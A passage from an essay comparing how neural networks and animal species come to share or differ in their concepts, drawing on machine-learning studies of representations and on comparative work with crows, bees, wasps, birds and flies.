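*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, presents a more moderate version of the view. It accepts that learners often arrive at the same concepts and explains this by analogy with convergent evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct reptiles called ichthyosaurs had very different ancestors but look alike, because they all needed to swim fast without wasting energy and the physics of water favours certain shapes.

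But their shared shape also depends on a backbone, which evolved only once and was inherited by all three groups. Squid and octopuses hunt in the same water without one, and their bodies are very different. The water and the need for speed narrowed the options for animals that already had a particular build. The corresponding claim about concepts is that learners converge when they have similar data, pressures and tasks, and few solutions work well.

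Some of these pressures apply almost everywhere. Computation uses energy, so any learner benefits from short descriptions, such as an apple's position and momentum instead of the state of every atom in it. The post therefore predicts that aliens under the same physics would have arithmetic, geometry and approximate objects. Aliens who also lived at our scale and in similar surroundings should have something like containers, paths and tools. Concepts such as chairs, money and promises would be likely only if the aliens studied Earth or learned from human data.

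According to the post, convergence is also likely to be fragile when conditions change. Standard image classifiers agree with people about ordinary photographs of apples, but adding noise that people barely notice can make a classifier confidently label an apple as a toaster. The post contrasts these with classifiers that Fort and colleagues trained on several resolutions of each image at once. The changes that still fooled those classifiers made sense to people. For instance, the changes that turned a cloud into a mountain gave it a dark outline and made its white areas into snow. A human-like concept of a mountain seems to have required the right architecture as well as the right pictures. The larger concern in the post is that a model's concept of "good" may match ours only under similarly narrow conditions.

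*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* treats natural latents as one important source of convergence, but denies that they determine which abstractions a learner will use. Unlike Wentworth, it doesn't take convergence as evidence that the shared concept lies in the world.

### Whether the view can fail

A theory that attributes every agreement to shared constraints and every difference to different constraints could explain any result. Bosch and colleagues come close to such a theory. They say that when light-sensing systems evolve independently several times, the constraints overlap "on a deeper structural level", and they say nearly the same of networks that look different but align. They also allow that some representations may be universal, since sight, echoes and whiskers can all reveal a solid obstacle. In one illustration, they interpret the same simulated data first as a single cluster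 with outliers and then as several clusters.

Researchers could test the hypothesis by listing the constraints in advance, scoring how many each pair of systems shares, and predicting alignment from the scores before measuring it. The hypothesis would fail if the scores predicted alignment no better than general capability did. One result favours the hypothesis on this point. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports that a text network with 109 million parameters, trained on pairs of observations of the same scene, aligned with two vision models more closely than every language model in the comparison, including one with 72 billion parameters. On the same texts, training on pairs needed 42 times fewer examples than next-word prediction to reach a given alignment. So the objective mattered more than size here, although the paper treats the result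 as support for the Platonic hypothesis, and next-word prediction might still reach the same representation with more examples.

The hypothesis would also be doubtful if systems with identical constraints differed in their concepts as much as systems with different constraints. Networks that differ only in their random starting weights can learn somewhat different concepts, which is weak evidence against the hypothesis. Its defenders could count the starting weights as a constraint, but if "constraint" covers everything that influences a learner, the hypothesis is true by definition and predicts nothing.

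Another objection is that the constraints learners share may themselves reflect the structure of the world. A commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* argues that the important pressures, to predict well and to use little time and memory, are practically universal, so convergent and natural abstractions differ little. Wings evolved repeatedly because air behaves the same way for every animal that tries to fly. Even the tick can rely on butyric acid only because all mammals give it off. By contrast, *Abstractions are not Natural* attributes shared abstractions almost entirely to similarities between the systems that have them.

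The objection is convincing for solid obstacles but much less so for chairs. The world contains far more regularities than any learner tracks, and the tick's way of life explains why she tracks this one. Wentworth accepts this. The remaining dispute is whether a learner's needs also change the boundaries of a concept. If natural abstractions are discrete, as he claims, two learners may pick different ones but shouldn't end up with slightly different versions of the same one. The tick's category is close to "mammal", but it includes a warm membrane that smells right and would presumably exclude a dead, cold mammal.

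## The view that architecture and training history decide much of the outcome

Training scores a network only on its outputs, so two internal arrangements that produce the same outputs get the same score. On the third view, the network's architecture and the path its training took determine which arrangement it ends up with. Bosch and colleagues expect the differences between systems to be systematic, but on the third view some are accidents of the starting weights or of the order in which the network learned things.

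### One function, many representations

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work this out for two-layer linear networks, which are simple enough to solve exactly. The first layer turns an input $x$ into hidden activity $h=W_1x$, and the second turns that into the output $W_2h$. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

$$(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)=W_2W_1$$

so a network can stretch or shear its hidden activity by $Q$, undo the change in the next layer, and still compute the same function.

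Suppose a network receives two facts about an item, whether it moves and whether it is edible, and has to report both. A fly is (1, 1), a rolling pellet is (1, 0) and a berry is (0, 1). Network A passes both facts on unchanged. Network B doubles the first and halves the second, then reverses this at the output, and network C does the opposite:

$$W_1^A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_1^B=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},\quad W_1^C=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

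In each case $W_2$ is the inverse of $W_1$, so all three networks give the same correct answers.

| Network | Fly | Pellet | Berry | Fly–pellet distance | Fly–berry distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| B | (2, ½) | (2, 0) | (0, ½) | ½ | 2 |
| C | (½, 2) | (½, 0) | (0, 2) | 2 | ½ |

Network B groups the fly with the pellet, while network C groups it with the berry. The pellet and the berry are about 2.06 apart in both, so the RSA score between B and C is −0.44, even though the two networks give the same answer for every item. A probe that reads "edible" from network A whenever the second unit exceeds 0.75 would miss both the fly and the berry in network B. But B and C would be identical under a comparison that allows any linear map.

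A penalty on large weights removes this freedom. The squared weights add up to 4 in network A and to 8.5 in B and C, so the penalty favours A. Rotating A's hidden activity keeps the total at 4, but it also leaves all the distances unchanged. Braun and colleagues prove that the solutions with the smallest weights always share one set of similarities, which the training data determine.

Random noise in the weights has a similar effect. Network B doubles any error in its first-layer weight for edibility, and C does the same for movement. The solutions that best withstand this noise also share one set of similarities, although these can differ from the ones a weight penalty selects. Noise in the inputs doesn't favor any of these arrangements, because networks that compute the same function respond to it identically. For the same reason, we can't tell which arrangement a network has from how well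 it performs on new examples.

Large nonlinear networks have similar freedom. The team trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then altered it until its hidden activity for 1,024 images, plotted together, formed a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before. This shows that strange solutions exist, but the team had to search for this one deliberately. Ordinary training from small starting weights had produced activity that reflected the digits.

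### Two skulls

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which ordinary training produced the stranger network. It uses images from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A small network generated each picture by taking a pixel's position and returning its colour. A visitor saw 15 pictures and picked one or more as parents, and the software varied their networks to make the next generation. One line of descent ended in a picture of a skull.

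The researchers gave the skull network's architecture random weights and trained it to reproduce the picture by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce error. The resulting skull looks the same as the bred network's. Position is the only input, so each unit's activity can also be drawn as a picture. In the bred network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The SGD network contains a patchwork of irregular shapes and has no symmetry until the output layer. Changing a single weight in the bred network can open the mouth or close one eye, while in the SGD network it only distorts the picture.

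Kumar and colleagues call the SGD network's representation *fractured*, because it handles the two sides of the skull separately, and *entangled*, because parts that should be independent affect each other. They also looked at combinations of units and varied many weights at once, in case the order was hidden, but found the same disorder.

Their main explanation is each network's history. Among the skull's ancestors, symmetry appeared first, then something like a face, and only then a skull, so each step could reuse the one before. SGD trained directly on the finished picture. The breeding software doesn't seem to explain the difference on its own. In an earlier study, Woolley and Stanley aimed the same evolutionary algorithm at a fixed target picture, without human visitors, and it produced networks with more units and connections than the originals.

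However, this comparison doesn't hold the objective fixed. Picbreeder rewarded whatever visitors liked at each step, and people tend to like symmetry. The two skulls show that behaviour doesn't determine representation, but we can't use them to separate the effect of the order of learning from the effect of the different rewards along the way. Learning a general rule about skulls would also do little to reduce the training error of an SGD network that draws only one. Kumar and colleagues leave open whether training on many skulls would unify the network's representation of the skull's two sides.

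Evidence from language models is harder to interpret. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3, a model from 2020, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the total wrong for chickens, ducks and geese, which suggests that it had no single procedure for adding. GPT-4 got such sums right, but correct answers alone can't show whether it had acquired a general procedure or just more special cases.

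The difference has practical effects. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that networks with well-organised internals forgot less than SGD networks over 20 rounds of further training. The SGD networks forgot much less when the new training required only a change that their structure could easily make, such as scaling the whole output. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) reports that adding "unified factored organizers" to ordinary training produced better-organised networks for Picbreeder images. In modular division, networks often memorise the training examples long before they can solve new ones, and adding the organizers cut the training needed to solve new ones more than tenfold.

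### Features that take up unequal space

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested the effect of training history while holding the final objective fixed. They gave small networks 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, and trained them to report two features. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned to report both perfectly, including on new examples.

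The team then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer's activity each feature explained. In the version that *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes, the easy feature explained over 50 per cent and the hard one about 5 per cent. Network B above has the same kind of imbalance, with 16 times as much variance in its movement unit as in its edibility unit.

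Learning order explains part of the gap. Networks normally learn the easy feature first. When the team trained them on the hard feature until they had mastered it, and only then added the easy one, the gap narrowed. These networks performed the same task as the others with similar accuracy, but their representations differed. Features present in 10 per cent of the examples also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in half.

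The rest of the gap seems to arise because a hard feature can be computed in several ways. To detect that exactly one of two inputs is on, a network can check for "at least one, but not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods use different intermediate steps, so the activity spreads over more directions. When the researchers counted all the activity related to the four inputs, the gap disappeared in networks that had learned the hard feature first.

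A feature can account for a small share of the variance in a network's activity and still be important. When the team shifted the activity along the direction for the hard feature, the network's answers about that feature flipped, while its answers about the easy one stayed the same. But similarity scores depend heavily on variance. Under representational similarity analysis (RSA), a network that computed both features looked much like one that computed only the easy feature. In some cases, networks trained on the same hard task looked less like each other than like networks trained on easy tasks.

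Representations are often biased towards features that are easy to learn, but the architecture can change this bias. For images of coloured, textured shapes, plain convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, represented colour with more variance than shape. ResNets, which add connections that skip layers, did the opposite, although colour was still easier for them to learn. The direction of the bias changed again when the images contained three objects.

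### Number without counting

Architecture can also make a network sensitive to a feature that its training objective does not require it to detect. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, trained a convolutional network to sort photographs into 1,000 categories of object. They showed it 336 images of between 1 and 30 dots, in three sets that controlled for properties such as total area, density and shape. They counted a unit as number-selective if its activity varied significantly with the number of dots but not with the set. Of 37,632 units in the final convolutional layer, 3,601 (9.6 per cent) met this criterion. Each responded most to a particular number of dots and less to numbers further from it, much like neurons in a monkey's prefrontal cortex. With only these units as input, a small added network judged whether two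 images had the same number of dots with 81 per cent accuracy.

Number-tuned units turned out not to require training on photographs. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, found them after randomly shuffling the weights within each layer of a network. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, gave the network of Nasr and colleagues random weights, and 12.8 per cent of its units passed the same test for number tuning. They took this as a sign that the test was faulty. In the trained network, the share of units that passed fell to about 2 per cent with 20 images per condition instead of seven, and to zero with 80.

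Zhang and Wu conclude that the network has no sense of number, but its units may well respond to number along with other features. Only about 1 per cent of units would pass the original test by chance. The test also requires that a unit show no significant effect of the image set, so a larger sample makes it harder to pass by exposing even slight effects of a dot's size or shape.

*Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) supports this view. It compared an untrained network with one of the same architecture trained on photographs. Number-selective units made up 7.7 per cent of the untrained network and 5.7 per cent of the trained one. A simple classifier that read these units' activity picked the image with more dots about equally well in both cases, with 84.5 per cent accuracy for the untrained network and 85.4 per cent for the trained one.

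The trained and untrained networks differed when number conflicted with proportion. The classifier now had to choose the image with the larger share of white dots when the other image had more white dots in total, for example, four out of six rather than six out of twelve. It was right 49.9 per cent of the time with the untrained network, about chance, and 60.6 per cent with the trained one. Across 12 architectures, training on photographs moved number and proportion into more separate directions of activity. Self-supervised training and training on synthetic images also separated them, so the effect didn't depend on category labels or photographs.

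The number-selective units that a network has before it is trained on numbers also contribute little after that training. In *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations*, Mistry, Strock and colleagues (2023) trained a network that could already recognise objects to classify images by the number of dots, from one to nine. Its accuracy rose from 13.1 to 99.6 per cent. In the highest of its four main layers, only 2.9 per cent of the original number-selective units kept their preferred number, and removing the units that kept it did not reduce accuracy. The architecture had supplied a rough signal that varied with number, which is probably too little to count as a concept of number.

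### How much freedom remains in practice

A task may have many solutions, but this matters little if training nearly always finds the same one. Huh and colleagues rely on networks' tendency to find simple solutions, and *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes how strong this tendency can be. On many tasks modelled on neuroscience experiments, recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves, converge on effectively the same minimal solution. Some of their solutions look different but work in the same way.

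Training on varied tasks narrows the choice further. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) compared pairs of networks that had no training task in common, with each network trained on one, two or three tasks. All the networks performed well, but those trained on two or three tasks had more similar representations, with a CKA score of about 0.85 in the later layers. This is good evidence that the variety of tasks matters, and not just how well a network performs them. But CKA gives most weight to the features that account for the most variance, so networks with a score of 0.85 could still differ on a feature that accounts for only 5 per cent of the variance.

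The case for scale is weaker. Lampinen and colleagues cite other work that found similar imbalances between features in larger models with more natural data. Nobody has yet reported the experiment with many skulls that Kumar and colleagues propose.

Even small networks trained on a single task can organize themselves differently from run to run. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) repeatedly trained recurrent networks to produce several brain-like rhythms. In most runs, the units that produced the slow theta rhythm stayed relatively independent of the others, while the relations among the units that produced the faster rhythms varied. The paper attributes this to the task, which seems to constrain theta more tightly than the faster rhythms.

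## What animal species represent alike and what they represent differently

Biologists can't rerun evolution the way researchers can retrain a small network, so they compare species. If two distant lineages developed the same representation independently, something they have in common probably favoured it, such as the physics of their surroundings or a shared need. If close relatives with similar eyes and brains represent different things, differences in their ways of life are a likely reason. Both inferences depend on what the species inherited from their last common ancestor, which is often hard to establish.

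### Number in crows, monkeys and fish

In monkeys, crows and people, many neurons are tuned to particular numbers of dots. Andreas Nieder recorded from single neurons in monkeys and crows that saw a group of dots and, after a short delay, had to recognise another group with the same number. *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* compares the results with recordings from people. The monkeys' number-tuned neurons are in the frontal and parietal cortex, the human ones are in the medial temporal lobe, and the crows' are in the nidopallium caudolaterale, which some researchers regard as a bird's equivalent of the prefrontal cortex. Nieder also helped to find number-tuned units in a network trained on photographs.

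The tuning also has the same shape in each species. Neurons that prefer larger numbers respond to a wider range of them, and the animals' mistakes follow the same pattern. We would expect this if the neurons represented number on a logarithmic scale. In a simple model, a neuron that prefers the number $n_0$ responds to $n$ dots with strength

$$r(n)=\exp\left(-\frac{(\log n-\log n_0)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

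where $\sigma$ sets the width of the tuning. A neuron that prefers 4 responds equally to 2 and 8, because each differs from 4 by a factor of two. A neuron that prefers 8 responds equally to 4 and 16, which is a range twice as wide.

Birds and mammals have evolved separately for about 320 million years, and *Format-dependent and format-independent representation of sequential and simultaneous numerosity* describes the architecture of their endbrains as radically different. The crow's number neurons therefore seem to have evolved independently. But the same paper lists evidence that reptiles, amphibians and fish can also distinguish numbers of items. If all these groups can, the simplest explanation is that crows and monkeys inherited the ability from an early vertebrate.

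*Neural Basis of Number Sense in Larval Zebrafish* reports number-selective neurons in fish three days after fertilisation, from recordings of about 17,500 active neurons per larva. The larvae start hunting on the fifth day and swimming in groups at around the 24th. The team interprets the early appearance of these neurons as a sign that a sense of number is essential for survival. The timing is at least as consistent with the possibility that rough tuning to number arises by default in many kinds of visual circuit, since networks with random weights also contain number-tuned units. If so, the agreement between crows and monkeys is better evidence that visual systems pick up number easily than that these animals need it.

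### Number in bees

Bees would provide better evidence of independent origin, since insects and vertebrates last shared an ancestor more than 500 million years ago. But researchers dispute whether bees use number at all. *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks* (2021) reused the displays from a well-known honeybee experiment. Ten bees found sugar at displays with more shapes and bitter quinine at displays with fewer, and another ten learned the reverse. Every display had the same total black area, but the number of shapes correlated strongly with the total length of their edges (0.93) and the fineness of the pattern (0.92). In later tests, the bees relied on cues like these rather than on number.

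*Quantitative abilities of invertebrates*, a review of the dispute, reports how Howard and colleagues, who ran several of the original experiments, answered earlier critics. They said they had used thousands of different patterns and controlled for surface area, density and spatial arrangement. *An insect brain organizes numbers on a left-to-right mental number line* describes a different kind of test. Bees that had learned one number were shown a new number, displayed identically on the left and the right, and the side they preferred depended on the number they had learned. Both sides had the same edge length, so the bees could not have chosen by comparing the edge lengths of the two sides. But bees that ordered edge lengths, rather than numbers, from left to right would have behaved the same way, unless edge length stayed constant when the number changed.

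More flowers nearly always have a greater total edge length, so a bee in a meadow would lose little by using edge length instead of number, much as a frog loses little by reacting to small dark moving things. For now, bees are therefore weak evidence that the concept of number evolves repeatedly.

### Maps of place and direction

Each place cell in a rat's hippocampus fires when the rat passes through a particular part of its surroundings. Connected regions contain head direction cells, which fire when the rat faces a particular direction, and boundary vector cells, which respond to its position relative to an edge.

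Birds have place cells too. *Spatial cognition and the avian hippocampus* describes clear examples in tufted titmice, zebra finches and freely flying barn owls. In the titmice and finches, the cells become sparser from the front of the hippocampus to the back, and rodents have a similar gradient from top to bottom.

Pigeons represent space differently from rats. *Remembering rewarding futures* reports that cells in the right half of a pigeon's hippocampus fire mainly at goals, while cells in the left half fire along the paths between them. This activity weakens greatly when the food is scattered at random, whereas a rat's place cells cover the whole area whether or not it contains a fixed goal. Hough (2022) points out in *Neural Substrates of Homing Pigeon Spatial Navigation* that people have bred homing pigeons for centuries to return to one place. A map built around goals would suit such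 birds, but the recorded pigeons were walking, and only a few bird species have been studied, so we can't yet attribute the difference to breeding.

*Boundary vector cells in the goldfish central telencephalon encode spatial information* describes cells that respond to the edges of the environment. *Mapping spatial memory in teleosts* reports that damage to the goldfish's lateral pallium impairs its ability to navigate using a map of its surroundings. It also reports that the corresponding region in cichlid fish resembles the mammalian hippocampus in anatomy and gene activity. The goldfish's boundary cells are probably inherited, and the maps of fish, birds and mammals may therefore come from one ancestor that lived more than 400 million years ago.

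If so, these maps are not separate cases of convergence. But lineages often lose traits they stop using, as cave fish have lost their eyes, so a spatial map that survived in animals that swim, fly and burrow must have remained useful in very different niches.

Flies provide a better case for independent origin. In 2015 Seelig and Jayaraman recorded from a ring of neurons in the brains of walking fruit flies. A patch of activity moved around the ring as the fly turned, and it persisted in darkness, without visible landmarks. In mammals, the head direction cells don't physically form a ring, but their combined activity also runs through a closed loop as the animal turns.

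This resemblance comes from geometry. An animal that turns through 360 degrees faces the same way as before, so any accurate representation of heading has to return to where it started. This holds for any animal that needs to keep track of its heading, and the world determines the shape of this code more completely than it determines the shape of the code for number.

### Separate circuits from inherited parts

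Biologists can also study embryos to find out whether two circuits evolved separately. In birds, reptiles and mammals, sensory information passes through three kinds of neuron in the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain. The first receives input from the thalamus, the second combines signals, and the third sends the result to other parts of the brain. This circuit is so similar in the three groups that some biologists concluded their common ancestor already had it.

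*Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, 2025) compares how chicks, geckos and mice build these circuits. The researchers injected chick embryos with a chemical that marks cells as they form. In one of the chick's main sensory regions, the neurons that receive input from the thalamus form first. In the mouse, other neurons form before the ones that receive this input, and the neurons that combine signals form last. The two circuits also grow from different parts of the embryonic pallium. The part that produces this region in a chick mostly becomes the amygdala and the smell cortex in a mouse. Geckos have one circuit that develops in the same order as the mouse's and another that develops in the same order as the chick's.

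The team concludes that these brain circuits in birds and mammals evolved separately and converged on a similar function. Co-author Marco Grillo compares them to the wings of birds and bats in Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025). Both wings are modified forelimbs, though, so they share inherited parts, just as sharks and dolphins share a backbone.

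Birds and mammals may also have inherited parts of their brain circuits from a common ancestor. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues found that neurons that excite others had diverged between chicks and mice, while neurons that release the inhibitory transmitter GABA had stayed much the same. However, *Cell-type specific pallial circuits shape categorical tuning responses in the crow telencephalon* holds that neither kind of neuron in these bird circuits has a counterpart in the mammalian neocortex. Some cells in the bird hippocampus have gene activity like that of mammals, according to Labroots (2025), which also draws on a companion paper by Zaremba and colleagues. This similarity fits an inherited map of place.

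The argument from embryos holds only if an inherited circuit would still develop in the inherited way. Other structures don't always do so. For example, different species of nematode worm use different signals to form very similar egg-laying openings. And even if the crow's circuit is new, its sense of number may not be, since a lineage can keep an ability while the tissue that produces it changes.

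### Colours and stars

Bosch and colleagues point to cases where species clearly differ. Mantis shrimp, for example, have sixteen types of photoreceptor, twelve of them for colour, while people have three for colour. In 2014 Thoen and colleagues trained mantis shrimp to choose between lights of different wavelengths and found that they distinguished colours much less finely than twelve receptor types would suggest.

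People can tell similar colours apart because their visual system compares the outputs of receptors with overlapping ranges, and the balance between these outputs shifts with small changes in wavelength. Thoen and colleagues suggested that mantis shrimp instead scan an object with their twelve colour receptors and recognise its colour from the pattern of responses, without comparing them in this way. This would take little processing but give a coarse answer. So we can't infer which distinctions an animal represents from its receptors alone, because later processing can discard most of the detail.

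An extra receptor lets hummingbirds see colours that people can't. People see purple when light stimulates the cones for short and long wavelengths much more than the cones for medium wavelengths, which no single wavelength can do. With three types of cone, people have only one such pair of types with another in between. Birds have a fourth type, which responds to ultraviolet or violet light, so they have three such pairs: blue with red, ultraviolet with green, and ultraviolet with red. In an experiment reported in 2020, Stoddard and colleagues used lights of different colours to mark feeders of sugar water and plain water for wild hummingbirds in Colorado. The birds learned to tell ultraviolet-plus-green from green, and ultraviolet-plus-red from red, although the colours in each pair look the same to people.

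The Platonic view and the Umwelt view both predict that a species without an ultraviolet receptor will miss distinctions that depend on one, so these colours don't help us choose between the two views.

The Bogong moth is a more informative example because people can see the stars it uses. Each spring these moths fly up to 1,000 kilometres across south-eastern Australia to cool mountain caves that they have never visited. In 2025 Dreyer and colleagues reported that tethered moths flew in the right direction for the season under an artificial starry sky, with the Earth's magnetic field cancelled out. Neurons in several parts of the moth's brain responded when the sky rotated and fired most when the moth faced south. Many animals, including fruit flies and rats, represent heading, but the cues they use depend on their niche. The moth's way of life makes the night sky a useful cue.

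### Wasps that learn faces and wasps that don't

Comparisons between closely related species come nearest to a controlled experiment, because the species share most of their anatomy. Queens of the northern paper wasp, *Polistes fuscatus*, often start nests in groups with a strict hierarchy. Their faces vary in colour and pattern, and the queens use these differences to recognise one another, which reduces fighting. Queens of the closely related *P. metricus* usually nest alone, and their faces look much alike.

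Sheehan and Tibbetts (2011), in *Specialized Face Learning Is Associated with Individual Recognition in Paper Wasps*, trained both species in a T-shaped maze with an electrified floor. One arm had a safe zone. The zone switched sides between trials, but the same one of two pictures always marked it. Twelve wasps trained on each kind of picture, and each wasp had 40 trials.

The wasp *P. fuscatus* learned to distinguish two faces of its own species faster and more accurately than two simple patterns. It also learned faces better than caterpillars, even though it hunts caterpillars. It did worse when researchers digitally removed the antennae from the faces or rearranged their parts. *P. metricus* chose between its own species' faces no better than chance, and did better with patterns and caterpillars.

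The similarity of *P. metricus* faces is not the only reason the species struggled to learn them. When Sheehan and Tibbetts tested each species on the other's faces, *P. fuscatus* learned both sets better. *P. metricus* made some progress with *P. fuscatus* faces, reaching 66 per cent correct in the last ten trials, but removing the antennae from those faces did not significantly change its performance. The two species learned patterns and caterpillars equally well, and eye measurements suggest that *P. metricus* has sharper vision, so the difference between them is specific to faces.

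The difference in face learning could still come from experience rather than inheritance, because the wasps had grown up among different faces. PBS's *This Wasp Can Recognize Faces. Others Aren't So Lucky* describes how Tibbetts and her colleagues raised some wasps with their own species and others with a different one. *P. fuscatus* still learned faces well after living with *P. metricus*. *P. metricus* improved after only five days with *P. fuscatus*, though it never did as well as *P. fuscatus*. A more distant relative, *P. dominula*, did not improve regardless of which species it lived with. *P. metricus* had therefore done worse partly because it lacked training data, while *P. dominula* does not seem to be built to learn from such data.

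Tibbetts suggests that the hidden ability of *P. metricus* to learn faces may be left over from an ancestor. *Dynamic neurogenomic responses to social interactions and dominance outcomes* infers that individual recognition evolved recently in *P. fuscatus*, since other close relatives lack it. Both could be true if the ancestor could learn faces a little and only *P. fuscatus* came to rely on them.

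Individual recognition also differs within *P. fuscatus*. In *Geographic differences in individual recognition linked with social but not nonsocial cognition*, Pardo-Sanchez, Moon and Tibbetts (2025) trained 18 wasps from Michigan, where the species recognises individuals, and 16 from Pennsylvania, where it does not. The Michigan wasps learned faces, while the Pennsylvania wasps did no better than chance. Other wasps from the two populations did equally well at learning and remembering colours and odours.

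This rules out a general difference in learning ability, but it is weaker evidence that way of life caused the difference. The known social difference between the populations is recognition, so an explanation based on niche needs a separate reason why recognition is advantageous in Michigan but not in Pennsylvania. The number of queens on a nest provides such a reason for the difference between the species.

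### One face, two meanings

*P. dominula* does pay attention to faces, but for another purpose. Black spots on its face indicate fighting ability, and unfamiliar rivals use them to decide whether to fight. In *Individual recognition is associated with viewpoint-independent face recognition in a species-specific way*, Tibbetts, Weise and colleagues (2025) asked whether this species can recognise a face from a new angle.

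Researchers first taught wasps to approach either pairs of identical colours or pairs of different ones. Then they showed the wasps two pairs of face photographs, one of the same wasp twice and one of two different wasps, with one face in each pair turned by 0, 30 or 60 degrees. *P. fuscatus* recognised faces of both species across these changes of angle. *P. dominula* succeeded when no face was turned, but failed with turned faces of either species.

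So *P. fuscatus* represents something closer to "this individual", a representation that stays the same when the wasp turns its head, while *P. dominula* may represent only a pattern seen from the front. That should be enough for *P. dominula*, since rivals usually inspect each other in a fixed way before a fight. This is stronger evidence for the Umwelt view than an extra colour receptor is, because both species can see the photographs but represent the same faces differently.

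In Georgia Tech's *The Neural Correlates of Identity Recognition In A Wasp* (2025), Christopher Jernigan describes his recordings from the brains of *P. fuscatus* wasps. Neurons in many areas respond to the outline of a wasp seen from the front. A small region also contains "wasp cells", which respond selectively to full images of wasps facing forwards and tend to respond more strongly to certain faces or features. Faces that look more alike produce more similar activity across these cells. Primates have face cells with similar properties, although their eyes and brains evolved separately from those of wasps.

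The next step is to look for wasp cells in *P. metricus*. Any difference may be subtle, since *An Exploration of the Social Brain Hypothesis in Insects* reports that the visual areas of face-learning wasps are no larger than those of relatives that don't learn faces. Even among mammals, face cells can appear at different stages of processing. *A compressed hierarchy for visual form processing in the tree shrew* found strongly face-selective cells in the tree shrew's second visual area, but not in that of macaques, which have them at later stages.

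Evidence from wasps suggests that individual recognition evolves when it is useful in social life. But *Individual recognition in a jumping spider (Phidippus regius)* reports that this spider, which doesn't live in groups, can also recognise individuals. Either the spiders' occasional encounters with each other matter more than biologists assumed, or good vision makes recognition easy enough to evolve even when it has little benefit.

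### A fly with one fruit

*Drosophila sechellia*, a fruit fly from the Seychelles, feeds and breeds almost entirely on noni, a fruit that is toxic to most other flies. Its relative *D. melanogaster*, the common laboratory species, uses many kinds of fruit. In 2020 Auer and colleagues found that *D. sechellia* has smell receptors suited to noni's odours, and that more sensory neurons carry these signals to the next stage of the brain than in *D. melanogaster*. They moved versions of a receptor gene between species and showed that the receptor's tuning helps *D. sechellia* find noni.

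This experiment has an advantage over the wasp studies because the researchers changed one inherited part and observed the effect on behaviour. It also suggests how a niche can change what an animal represents without a new kind of brain. The smell system kept its general layout, but noni took up a larger share of it, much as some features take up more of a network's activity than others.

### Counting independent cases

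*P. fuscatus* and *P. metricus* provide only one comparison, and they differ in other ways besides how their queens nest. Adding more species may help less than it seems to. Suppose that four related species live in groups and learn faces, while four species from a neighbouring branch live alone and don't learn faces. There are 70 ways to choose four species out of eight, so if the species were independent, the chance that the four face-learners would be exactly the four group-living species would be 1 in 70, or about 1.4 per cent.

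But group living and face learning may each have evolved only once, in the ancestor of the first four species. The comparison would then contain one independent case instead of eight, and anything else that changed in that ancestor, such as its diet or climate, would correlate with face learning just as well. Joseph Felsenstein made this problem well known among biologists in 1985. The remedy is to count separate evolutionary changes instead of species, which makes the resemblance between wasps and primates more informative than a dozen more face-learning relatives of *P. fuscatus*.

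Inherited genes can also make traits that evolved separately more alike. Animals' eyes generally detect light with opsins, a family of proteins much older than eyes, so the light-sensing systems that Bosch and colleagues cite as an example of repeated evolution generally share inherited parts. When animals share parts like these, we can't tell how much of their similarity comes from solving the same problem and how much comes from the parts.

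Another bias is that researchers tend to test animals for human concepts. *Does Holistic Processing Require a Large Brain?* describes honeybees and common wasps that learned to distinguish photographs of human faces. Neither insect has an obvious use for human faces, so the result shows that training can produce this ability but is little evidence of what the insects represent in the wild. Similarly, neuroscientists look for place cells in birds because they know them from rats, and could easily miss a bird representation with no counterpart in rats. Published studies therefore probably overstate how often concepts recur across species.

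### Which concepts recur

The distinctions that recur most widely are useful for many tasks and follow from regularities that nearly every animal encounters. Heading and position are the clearest examples, and rough number is a weaker one. Another is whether something moves like a living thing. *Seeing life in the teeming world* (De Agrò, Galpayage Dona and Vallortigara, 2024) describes an experiment in which jumping spiders watched clouds of dots that moved either like the joints of a walking spider or at random. The spiders turned more often towards the random dots, so they could tell the two apart. People are sensitive to this difference too. In both spiders and people, rigid limb segments limit how joints can move relative to one another. Recognizing this kind of motion helps animals find food, avoid enemies and meet mates.

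Distinctions that serve one narrow purpose depend more on a species' niche. Noni matters to *D. sechellia* and hardly at all to its relatives; one population of a species may recognize individual faces when another doesn't. But distantly related animals with the same need can also develop the same narrow distinction, as wasps and primates did with face recognition. An animal's way of life therefore seems to affect which distinctions it makes and how finely, while geometry and physics limit the forms some of them can take.

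This pattern is tentative, because the most widespread distinctions are also the ones animals most likely inherited from a common ancestor. Heading, which both flies and mammals represent, is the best candidate for an exception. Number could be another if bees turn out to use it when edge length and the other cues are uninformative.

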